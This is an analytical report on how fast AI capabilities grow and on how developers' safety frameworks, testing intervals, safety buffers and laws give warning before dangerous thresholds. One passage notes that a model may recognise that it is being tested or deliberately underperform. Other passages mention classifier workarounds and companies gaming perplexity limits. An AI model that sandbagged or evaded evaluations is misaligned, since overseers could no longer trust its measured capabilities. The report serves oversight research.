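Testers can also give credit for partial success. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways of doing this in 2024. In the milestone method, testers divide a task into stages, test the model from the start of each stage, and multiply the success rates together. A model that passes each of five stages a quarter of the time completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts, so direct testing would need around 3,000 attempts to be fairly sure of one success. Forty attempts at each stage, 200 in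 all, give an estimate of the whole-task success rate that is probably right to within a factor of about three. This provides the lead time in the bottom row of the table above with less testing than the middle row requires.

The other method estimates how close a model is to doing a task alone by measuring how much expert help it needs. When the model gets stuck, it proposes several next steps and an expert picks the best. If the expert chooses from eight proposals on two occasions, the estimated chance of unaided success is 1/8 × 1/8, or 1 in 64.

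Højmark and colleagues tested both methods in 2024 and found that they tend to underestimate a model's real success rate. The milestone method assumes a fixed route through the task, but a model may find another. The expert method had the larger error, which can arise when more than one proposal would work. If four of the eight proposals would have worked, the model had a one-in-two chance of choosing well, but the method counts it as one in eight. Over two such choices, the estimate is sixteen times too low. On the logistic curve with a slope of 1, that is about four doublings at low success rates, which would delay the alert by about 14 months at the faster rate.

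Partial credit is still useful if testers don't convert it into a probability. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. A developer could set an alert for when a model completes, say, half the steps of an attack, long before any model completes them all. Some steps are much harder than others, so the developer would have to estimate the months of warning from how quickly earlier models progressed.

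### How far larger budgets raise the result

All of these methods measure a model under conditions the testers chose, and later users may give it more time, better tools or more computing power. The clearest recent measurement of the difference this makes comes from Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which applied METR's time-horizon method to 291 cybersecurity tasks. The tasks ranged from writing short terminal commands to exploiting known weaknesses in real software, and ten security professionals calibrated the time estimates.

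In the main results, which Clark quotes, the 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months across models released since 2019 and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. The two strongest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. AISI estimated a similar but somewhat shorter doubling time of 4.7 months, using different tasks and an 80% success rate.

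Those horizons were measured with a budget of two million tokens per task. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon on the same tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That increase is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at one doubling every 5.7 months.

Suppose the alert is set at a time horizon of one hour, measured with the smaller budget, and attackers become dangerous at sixteen hours with whatever budget they have. At a 5.7-month doubling time, the four doublings between them take 22.8 months, which leaves 10.3 months of usable warning after the 12.5 months of delays. If attackers use the larger budget, a model that measures one hour in the test already has a horizon of 3.4 hours when they use it. The lead time falls to 12.8 months and the usable warning to about a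 week. The difference between budgets doesn't cancel out here, because a threshold based on real harm depends on the attackers' budget.

Attackers can probably spend more than Lyptus did. On the Manifund grant page *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, Lyptus's founder says the published cyber work cost about $70,000, including around $10,000 for model access. A criminal group that expected a large ransom could justify spending that much on a single target.

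Part of the rise from 3.1 to 10.5 hours might be luck. If the researchers reran only the tasks the model had failed, it would pass some on the second attempt even without more tokens, and none of its earlier successes could turn into failures. In the extreme case, where the two attempts are independent and success follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a second attempt alone would add 1.3 doublings. The real effect is probably much smaller, because attempts at the same task often end the same way. Attackers can also try again after a failure, so the higher horizon may still be the right one for planning against threats that allow repeated attempts.

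AISI's cyber ranges provide separate evidence that larger token budgets improve performance. Performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%. AISI saw no sign of levelling off. The ranges measure progress through an attack, so this gain doesn't convert into doublings of a time horizon, but it suggests that the improvement Lyptus found would continue past 10 million tokens.

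The Lyptus figures imply that each doubling of the budget multiplies the horizon by about 1.7, which is as much as the trend adds in a little over four months. If that rate held at larger budgets, attackers with ten times the testers' budget would be about 14 months ahead of the test result. The figures cover only two budgets and one model, which is weak evidence for extrapolating that far. A developer can easily check the rate by running each new model at three or four budgets and measuring how much the horizon grows with each doubling. Since recent models gain the most from extra tokens, a margin measured on last year's model may be too small for this year's.

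Tools and extra training add to the gap. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a finished model without repeating its main training, such as better prompts, access to tools and fine-tuning. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute needed for the same effect. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. If effective compute triples every year, a fivefold increase represents about 18 months of progress and a twentyfold increase about 33 months. If it grows tenfold every year, they represent about 8 and 16 months.

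Only the part of that gain that others discover after the test should be subtracted from the lead time, because good testers already use prompts and tools. The gap between METR's two sets of testing software for GPT-4o equals roughly two months of progress at the 3.6-month doubling time, much less than the effect of the larger budget in the Lyptus study. But such comparisons include only existing methods, so they can't show how much a later invention will add.

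Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, give outsiders the most freedom to look for such improvements. Lyptus found that the best one it tested, GLM-5, was 5.7 months, or one doubling, behind the leading closed models. A developer of a closed model can restrict access or limit the tokens each user may spend, but those safeguards no longer control who can use the skill once a comparable open model is available. The lag therefore gives defenders about six more months to fix their own systems.

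A larger budget may not reveal what a model can do if the model recognises that it is being tested or deliberately underperforms. Where better elicitation would close the gap, developers can lower the alert threshold by the number of doublings they expect it to add. In the example above, an alert at 18 minutes with the smaller budget would correspond to about one hour with the larger one, and would restore the ten months of warning lost with the higher threshold.

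## Evaluation intervals and safety buffers in company frameworks and law

Company frameworks use two main triggers for a new round of dangerous-skill tests, elapsed time and growth in effective compute. The time trigger catches improvements to a finished model, such as better prompts or extra fine-tuning. The compute trigger catches a new model that is much stronger than the last one the company tested.

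### What the two triggers allow

If horizons double every 3.6 months, they double 0.8 times in three months and 1.7 times in six. Converting a compute trigger into doublings also requires the yearly growth in effective compute. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic roughly estimates this growth at 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. That is the product of 4.2-fold growth in computing power, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and an informally estimated threefold gain from improvements after training. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so only the first two factors should count towards its compute trigger. Together they give about twelvefold growth a year.

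The table shows how many months effective compute takes to grow by a given factor. The number in brackets is how many times a skill doubles in those months, at 3.6 months per doubling. The threefold column uses the Epoch AI estimate from the earlier conversion.

| Growth in effective compute | At threefold a year | At twelvefold a year | At 35-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 7.6 (2.1) | 3.3 (0.9) | 2.3 (0.6) |
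| Fourfold | 15.1 (4.2) | 6.7 (1.9) | 4.7 (1.3) |
| Sixfold | 19.6 (5.4) | 8.7 (2.4) | 6.0 (1.7) |

A company that tests only after every fourfold increase in effective compute could therefore let a skill double from one to four times between rounds. Most of that range comes from disagreement about how to measure effective compute. Adding a calendar limit removes the uncertainty, because the company then tests at whichever trigger comes first. With a six-month limit, the fourfold trigger comes first only if effective compute grows more than 16-fold a year, and with a three-month limit, only if it grows more than 256-fold.

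### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was placed at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous skills but are too unreliable to add much risk.

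A model counted as ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. It also counted if it met either condition after extra training that cost less than 1% of the original training. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

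Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. It set its alert thresholds below the capability levels that worried it, aiming for a safety buffer of sixfold effective compute between the two. The buffer was larger than the testing interval so that training could continue while the tests ran. If a model passes the alert threshold just after one round of tests, its effective compute will have grown fourfold by the next compute-triggered round, leaving a factor of 1.5 in the buffer. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the company then has about two months to finish testing and decide what to do. At 35-fold growth, it has six weeks.

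Two months is far too short to build new safeguards, but the plan did not require that. If a model reached the alert threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Because a pause stops the skill from growing, at least inside the company, the buffer has to cover the testing delays but not the response time.

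Slow responses require a much larger safety buffer. Anthropic guessed that security for ASL-4, the next level up, would need new research and "multiple years of advance planning". If training continued during two years of preparation, the skill would double 6.7 times at the current rate, so the alert would have to be set at about a hundredth of the dangerous level.

Anthropic also built some buffer into its scoring. Its example test for autonomy had five tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the alert threshold by passing half the tasks. If the tries were independent, a model with a 6.7% success rate per try would pass a task half the time. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, that model's 50% horizon is a fourteenth of the task length. The alert would therefore come 3.8 doublings before the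 horizon reached the task length, or 14 months at the current rate. Tries at the same task tend to end the same way, so the real margin was probably much smaller.

For higher safety levels, Anthropic thought it might need to test more often, for example after every doubling of effective compute.

### A longer interval and no fixed buffer

In October 2024 Anthropic instead lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. In its review of the policy's first year, posted on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that the latest round of tests had finished three days late, which let testers improve their elicitation. It also reported that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers. In the new policy's changelog, Anthropic added that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing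 over thorough tests and better methods.

The review also found that, in one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while skills improved fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need numerical predictions later. The new policy dropped the sixfold figure.

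The longer interval coincided with faster growth. At a seven-month doubling time, a skill grows by about a third in three months. METR later found that horizons had been doubling about every 3.6 months since 2024, and at that rate a skill more than triples in six months. The growth that could go unseen between rounds therefore rose from 0.4 doublings to 1.7. The longer interval doubled this figure, and the faster growth nearly doubled it again.

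Anthropic's reasons were still good, and it could not have consulted METR's trend, which first appeared in March 2025. Poor elicitation can also leave more capability undetected than a long interval does. Three extra months allow 0.8 doublings at the current rate, while a larger token budget added 1.8 doublings to GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon in the Lyptus study. If testers use the extra time to find a gap of that size, the longer interval is worthwhile. But this is an argument for more time on the difficult tests, and a company can run quick ones in between. The 2023 policy already allowed for this, with simple tests first and harder ones only for models that did well.

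Anthropic required itself to show that a model was safe enough instead of using a fixed buffer. It had to run a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed, which meant either four times the effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after training. Anthropic then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold, barring surprising advances in techniques that moderately resourced outsiders could use. If it could not do so, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Testers also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next round of testing.

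Under this rule, doubt alone is enough for a company to start its response, even if it doesn't know the size of the buffer. This helps when measurements are poor. But the alert depends on people inside the company admitting that they can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, at a time when admitting it would hurt the company. The rule also produces no estimate of lead time. Anthropic aimed to finish testing and decide within about a month, so a decision could come seven months after the previous trigger, or 1.9 doublings at the current rate.

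The policy kept one explicit precursor capability, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic expected a model to reach this point before it could automate AI research, and aimed to have the next level of security in place or nearly so by then.

In October 2024 the meaning of ASL-3 also changed, from a kind of model to a set of safeguards. The security safeguards should stop most attackers, including criminal groups, from stealing the model, but need not stop a state programme that specifically targets the company. The deployment safeguards should withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model. Both apply once a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security safeguards also apply once a model can fully automate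 the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

### Reports in place of a testing schedule

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the July version requires a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports assess the company's models, safeguards and remaining risks together. The first came out in February, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August followed six months later.

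Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. With reports every six months, the public's information can be seven months old by the time the next one appears, enough time for 1.9 doublings; with reports every three months, it can be four months old, enough for 1.1. Tests happen more often than this, since Anthropic also publishes new releases with a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks.

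Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Skills grow by only 0.3 doublings in 30 days, but the 30 days start when Anthropic makes this determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it after a model's skills improve.

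The fourfold compute trigger is no longer in force, though it might now have been useful because, unlike a fixed calendar, it requires more frequent evaluations when effective compute grows faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025. If growth in effective compute has sped up to match, from twelvefold to 144-fold a year, a fourfold trigger would now require a round of evaluations every 3.3 months instead of every 6.7.

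In a larger change, Anthropic no longer commits to pausing on its own until its safeguards are adequate. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. But it does commit to delaying as needed if it has a clear lead, or if it falls short of competitors that all have strong safety measures. It may also choose to pause in other cases.

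The argument about competitors is reasonable, but the change removes the guaranteed pause that made a narrow buffer workable. In 2023, a sixfold margin only had to last until the tests were finished, because the pause would leave time to respond. Now the lead time has to cover the response as well, and the current policy doesn't specify a buffer.

Anthropic has suggested that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible for automated research. In July 2026 it clarified that its current threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, requires the overall pace to rise. AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes do not meet the threshold, since the trend might well continue without accelerating.

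### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation, according to METR's quotation from version 3.0 of the company's framework. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause such harm, then works out the minimum capabilities each requires. It has separate levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment.

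In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. An early warning evaluation was meant to show when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. The company promised an "adequate" safety buffer but never quantified it, and later versions of the framework have no fixed testing interval.

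The safety buffer has to widen when growth speeds up, so defining the alert by the time to the next round has an advantage over using a fixed sixfold margin. With rounds every six months and two weeks of testing, the buffer would be 0.9 doublings if the doubling time is seven months and 1.8 if it is 3.6 months. This works only if testers use an up-to-date growth rate and keep to a known schedule. The buffer also doesn't include time to respond. Adding six months for a response raises it to 3.5 doublings at the faster rate.

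OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at High significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical creates a meaningful risk of a kind of severe harm with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards even during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. One way to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

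The High level therefore also serves as an alert for Critical, but nobody has estimated how many doublings separate them. The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, also had Low and Medium levels, which gave outsiders an earlier signal. It required a new evaluation whenever effective compute more than doubled, the strictest compute trigger of any major developer. At twelvefold compute growth a year, that means a round of evaluations every 3.3 months, or every 0.9 capability doublings. OpenAI dropped the trigger and the two lower levels in April 2025.

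One of the conditions in OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself can be met only after months of faster progress. A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time for a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second condition a lagging indicator. If "several" means three, the company would see as much progress as 15 months brought at the 2024 pace before the condition was met. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 4.2 doublings, more than the whole buffer in the opening case.

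The other condition could trigger the alert earlier, but it requires agreement on what counts as a superhuman scientist. Anthropic's threshold allows earlier action because it counts expected as well as observed acceleration. The company used this provision in a November 2026 filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), when it based its determination on what it expected from future models.

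In November 2026, OpenAI added two reviews, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass the first before it moves from research to staff use and the second before release, so testing happens before more people gain access. In the earlier model of growth by releases, testing every new model before release cut the chance of a late response from 52% to about 13% at the faster rate. The review before staff use also protects against risks inside the company. Neither review limits how far a skill can grow during training, before the first review.

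### The other companies

Nine other companies had published frameworks by December 2025. The table, drawn from METR's comparison, shows which of their frameworks contain the parts that matter most for warning time.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Timing of evaluations | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
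| Cohere | No | No | No | No |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | No | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A "yes" for timing can mean only that the company tests before release, during training or afterwards, not that it tests at a fixed interval. Timing matters even when the threshold for concern is clear. xAI relies more than most companies on quantitative benchmarks, so outsiders can tell what result would cause concern, but not how long a model might stay above that level before anyone tests it.

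Microsoft's framework comes closest to a series of alerts, because it grades each dangerous skill as low, medium, high or critical. For biological and similar weapons, medium means some help for an expert working on a known threat, and high includes meaningful help for someone with a general scientific education. A medium rating is therefore a warning that high may be next, but nobody has measured how fast models' biological skills grow, so we don't know how far ahead that warning comes.

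In its December 2025 grading, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objected to one developer's practice of waiting for "meaningful new capabilities" before testing. The same objection applies to Anthropic's 30-day rule. Both companies could answer that fixed intervals waste effort on models that have barely changed, and Anthropic's experience in 2024 supports this. Adding a maximum interval to the flexible trigger would address the objection with little extra work, since quick automated tests take only days.

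### European and Californian law

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In Measure 4.1, signatories commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that their model has not yet reached. That tier may be very close, since a company complies even if its model is only one doubling, or 3.6 months, away from reaching it.

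The same measure calls for a safety margin that accounts for improvements after testing and for weak elicitation. The Code lets signatories decide how large the margin is and when to run lighter tests, with trigger points that can depend on time, training compute or stage of development. For their most capable models on the market, signatories must normally update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months.

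The Code has stricter forecasting requirements than the company frameworks. Under Measure 1.1, signatories estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. This is close to a published estimate of lead time, but it goes to the AI Office instead of the public. The explanation may be more useful than the date, because an official who can see an outdated assumption can correct it. For example, a company that still assumes a seven-month doubling time would forecast 28 months for four doublings that now take 14.4 months.

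California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds" but don't have to, so a company can comply with a single threshold and no earlier alert. The law also doesn't require a safety buffer or a forecast.

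The law does require developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, in which time a skill that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The default schedule is every three months, or 0.8 doublings, but a company may propose another reasonable one. The summaries give officials some information about unreleased models, for which public trends are least informative. But they only have to cover assessments the company has made, and the law doesn't specify how often the company must test.

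### Agreed limits on capability

Under all of these rules, the developer decides how large the next step in capability will be. In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting the size of that step. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and it is another way of stating the training loss. Developers would commit to common limits and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

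Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed loosening the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, and requiring proof of adequate safeguards for each step. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

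A working limit would change the calculation of usable warning. If companies agreed to stop at a four-hour horizon, halfway in doublings between the alert and the danger in the opening case, the response could take nine months or two years and no model would reach sixteen hours in the meantime. A single release also couldn't jump past both thresholds. The remaining buffer would have to cover only measurement errors and growth the measure misses. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on the same logic, but a shared limit would also hold back competitors. Anthropic now says a pause by one company can't do that.

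In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on the company's behalf. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan argues that loss therefore misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

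The compute trigger in Anthropic's first policy had the same gap. The company tracked effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set, and added the three-month interval to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. A limit on perplexity would need a similar supplement, and Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the gap from open-weight reasoning models. Among models whose pretrained versions had the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. A perplexity limit would therefore at most halve the pace of progress. If index points correspond to doublings, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to about seven, and four doublings would take 28 months. After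 subtracting the 12.5 months of delays from earlier examples, the usable warning would be about 15 months, up from 1.9.

That would be a large gain from an imperfect measure, although growth would continue and the time to respond would still be limited. Across the confidence interval, the usable warning ranges from 7 to 29 months. The real figure is probably near or below the low end, because companies under a limit would move money and staff into methods the limit doesn't cover. Ivanov also warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models.

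Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least several months. They think it would help, but less than other ways of slowing development. They note that a company could game the limit, for example with an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, because such a model would predict ordinary text worse and so stay within the limit. They also list difficulties that Pachocki had raised himself, including that scores are hard to compare between companies and that perplexity has no direct link to evaluations anyone could act on. The second of these is more serious for warning, because a limit can hold a dangerous skill below its threshold only if someone has worked out what perplexity corresponds to that skill, and reinforcement learning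 keeps changing that correspondence.

Anthropic has on its own paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, according to a 30 November report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposes principles for legislation. Holding back a release gives the company more time to prepare safeguards against misuse by customers, but it does not by itself slow the growth of models' skills inside the company, where the risks from automated research arise first.

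## How much warning came before the thresholds crossed so far

Companies began to reach their own thresholds in 2025, so the calculated intervals can now be compared with some real ones. Each interval in the table starts on the day a company said publicly that its models were near a threshold or might have reached it. It ends when the company declared the threshold reached, or adopted the matching safeguards without being sure that it had been.

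| Skill and company | First public alert | What followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | Precaution, 22 May 2025 | 87 days |
| Biology, OpenAI | 25 February 2025 | Precaution, 17 July 2025 | 142 days |
| Biology, Google DeepMind | 1 August 2025 | Precaution, the same day | none |
| Hacking, Google DeepMind | by 1 August 2025 | No crossing up to Gemini 3.1 Pro | open |
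| Hacking, OpenAI's High level | 25 February 2025 | Treated as reached, February 2026 | about a year |
| Hacking, OpenAI's Critical level | 7 August 2026 | Declared reached, 1 September 2026 | 25 days |
| AI research, Anthropic | November 2025 | Threshold replaced, February 2026 | not measurable |

OpenAI's Critical rating for hacking is the only entry in which a company said outright that a model had crossed the threshold. For biology, companies acted because they could not rule out that a model had crossed it. The actual crossing may have come later or, in Google DeepMind's case, may not have happened at all.

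These intervals also differ from lead times, because a company chooses when to announce an alert, often on the day it releases a product. Seven entries from three companies are too few for a meaningful average, and they would not include a crossing that nobody noticed.

### Biology

Anthropic gave its warning with the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 (Wu, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*). The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that Anthropic kept the model under its ordinary ASL-2 safeguards but saw a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards", which are stricter.

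The evidence was mixed. In one trial, people had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Outside participants scored 24% on average without Claude and 50% with it, and Anthropic's own staff scored 27% and 57%. Both groups did about 2.1 times as well with Claude, but every plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic considered an improvement of up to 2.8-fold acceptable and thought a fivefold improvement would add significant risk.

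Scores cannot exceed 100%, however, so with control groups scoring 24% and 27%, the largest improvement this trial could have shown was about fourfold, short of the fivefold mark. The 2.8-fold mark was within reach, at average scores of 67% and 76%. Anthropic had also set a mark at an average score of 80%, which could be reached whatever the control groups scored.

Other tests had already stopped being reassuring. The model scored 69.7% on a 13-part virology task. Anthropic would have ruled out a crossing if the score were below 50% and assumed one if it were above 80%. The model also beat the human baseline on virology questions with images, and it did so well on a set of laboratory questions that Anthropic no longer relied on that test to rule out a crossing.

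The previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had performed about as well in the planning trial and on the virology questions, so the public alert came at least one model after much of the evidence for it. The true lead time may have been well over 87 days, but outsiders could not use the time before the announcement.

Expert forecasts did worse than the tests. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts predicted that AI would reach a particular virology result several years later than it did. That error is longer than any interval in the table. It comes from one question in one study, but lead times in biology depend on judgments of this kind.

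On 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*), Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for its next top model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it still did not know whether the model needed those protections. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests, and some outside testers said its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2 because its gains were smaller. The February forecast therefore fitted one of the next two models.

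Anthropic added that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. The earlier examples assumed two weeks for every round of tests. If testing slows down near the threshold, it further reduces the time left to respond, which is already shortest at that point.

### How long the safeguards took

Eighty-seven days would probably not have been enough to build these safeguards from nothing. Anthropic published its plans for them on 15 October 2024, when its teams were already at work, and activated the safeguards 219 days later. If the work had started with the February alert and taken just as long, the safeguards would have been ready on 1 October 2025, more than four months after the release of Opus 4. Under pressure, Anthropic might have worked faster or held the model back. The 219 days, about seven months, are a minimum because the work began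 before the plans were published. Still, this is one of the few real response times on record, and it falls between the six and nine months assumed in earlier examples.

By May Anthropic had classifiers, language models that watch conversations and block dangerous answers as they appear. It also had slower monitoring, rewards for people who reported ways around the classifiers, and, by its own count, more than 100 security controls. The first version of the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and testers had found a few potentially effective ways around them, for which Anthropic had identified fixes. The limits on how fast data could leave the company's servers were also preliminary.

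Anthropic had also made the requirement easier to meet. On 14 May, eight days before activating the safeguards, it amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. The change, which the company called a minor revision, may have helped the safeguards qualify on time.

OpenAI used its longer interval to practice using its safeguards. It wrote in its *Deep research system card* that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which is how it defines its High level, and that it expected to cross that level in the near future. It warned again in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* on 18 June 2025, 29 days before it released ChatGPT Agent. By then it had put first versions of its safeguards into existing models such as o3, which were still below High, so it could find faults in its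 filters and human review while a failure would do less harm.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company treated the model as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. The results were mixed. ChatGPT Agent corrected faulty laboratory protocols better than earlier models did, but worse than the median expert. It did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, though all of them, even the older GPT-4o, had already passed the average human score. When the biosecurity group SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature, it answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5.

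OpenAI reasoned that recent gains each looked minor but could together carry a model across the threshold. Comparing each new model only with the one before it can miss this kind of buildup. If each model is a fifth of a doubling better than the last, five comparisons in a row can each show little change while the skill doubles. A developer can avoid this by comparing every new model with the same earlier one.

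### An alert that went away

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) announced the biology alert, the model that triggered it and the extra safeguards all at once, so the public had no interval between them. Google DeepMind could not tell then whether Deep Think had reached the critical level. In November, its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) said that later analysis had confirmed that Deep Think had not.

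By then the company had also changed its definition of the critical level. The definition had covered significant help with scientific protocols for people with few resources, and now covers help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale. Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the biology alert threshold, even though it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on one set of laboratory questions and about the same on virology.

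Anyone who followed only the alerts would conclude that the skill had declined. Google DeepMind argues that the new version is better calibrated to real harm, which may be right, and it kept its safeguards on as a precaution. But alerts issued under different definitions can't be used to measure growth, and the definitions have kept changing. Google DeepMind added a new type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in April 2026, and Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May.

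The company's alert for hacking has lasted much longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered it, and Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro did too. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also past the alert and still below the critical level, according to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks AI companies' documents.

This could mean that the buffer is wide or that the company set the alert too low, and the test scores don't show which. Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google DeepMind's main test, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them three to four months later. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 newer challenges. The first set is now almost too easy to show further progress and the second is still too hard to show much, so neither is a good measure of how much buffer is left.

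### OpenAI's two levels for hacking

OpenAI first showed publicly that it was preparing for High in hacking about a year before it treated a model as High. In the February 2025 system card for deep research, the first model it rated Medium for hacking on the four-level scale it then used, OpenAI wrote that it had to keep preparing safeguards for High. It did not say when it expected to need them, though it had given a timeframe for biology.

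In July, ChatGPT Agent was still below High. OpenAI tested whether it and other models could attack the simulated network of a small online shop. None completed the attack unaided or with hints, but three did when OpenAI supplied part of the solution. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High.

About six months later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 7 August 2026). It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests.

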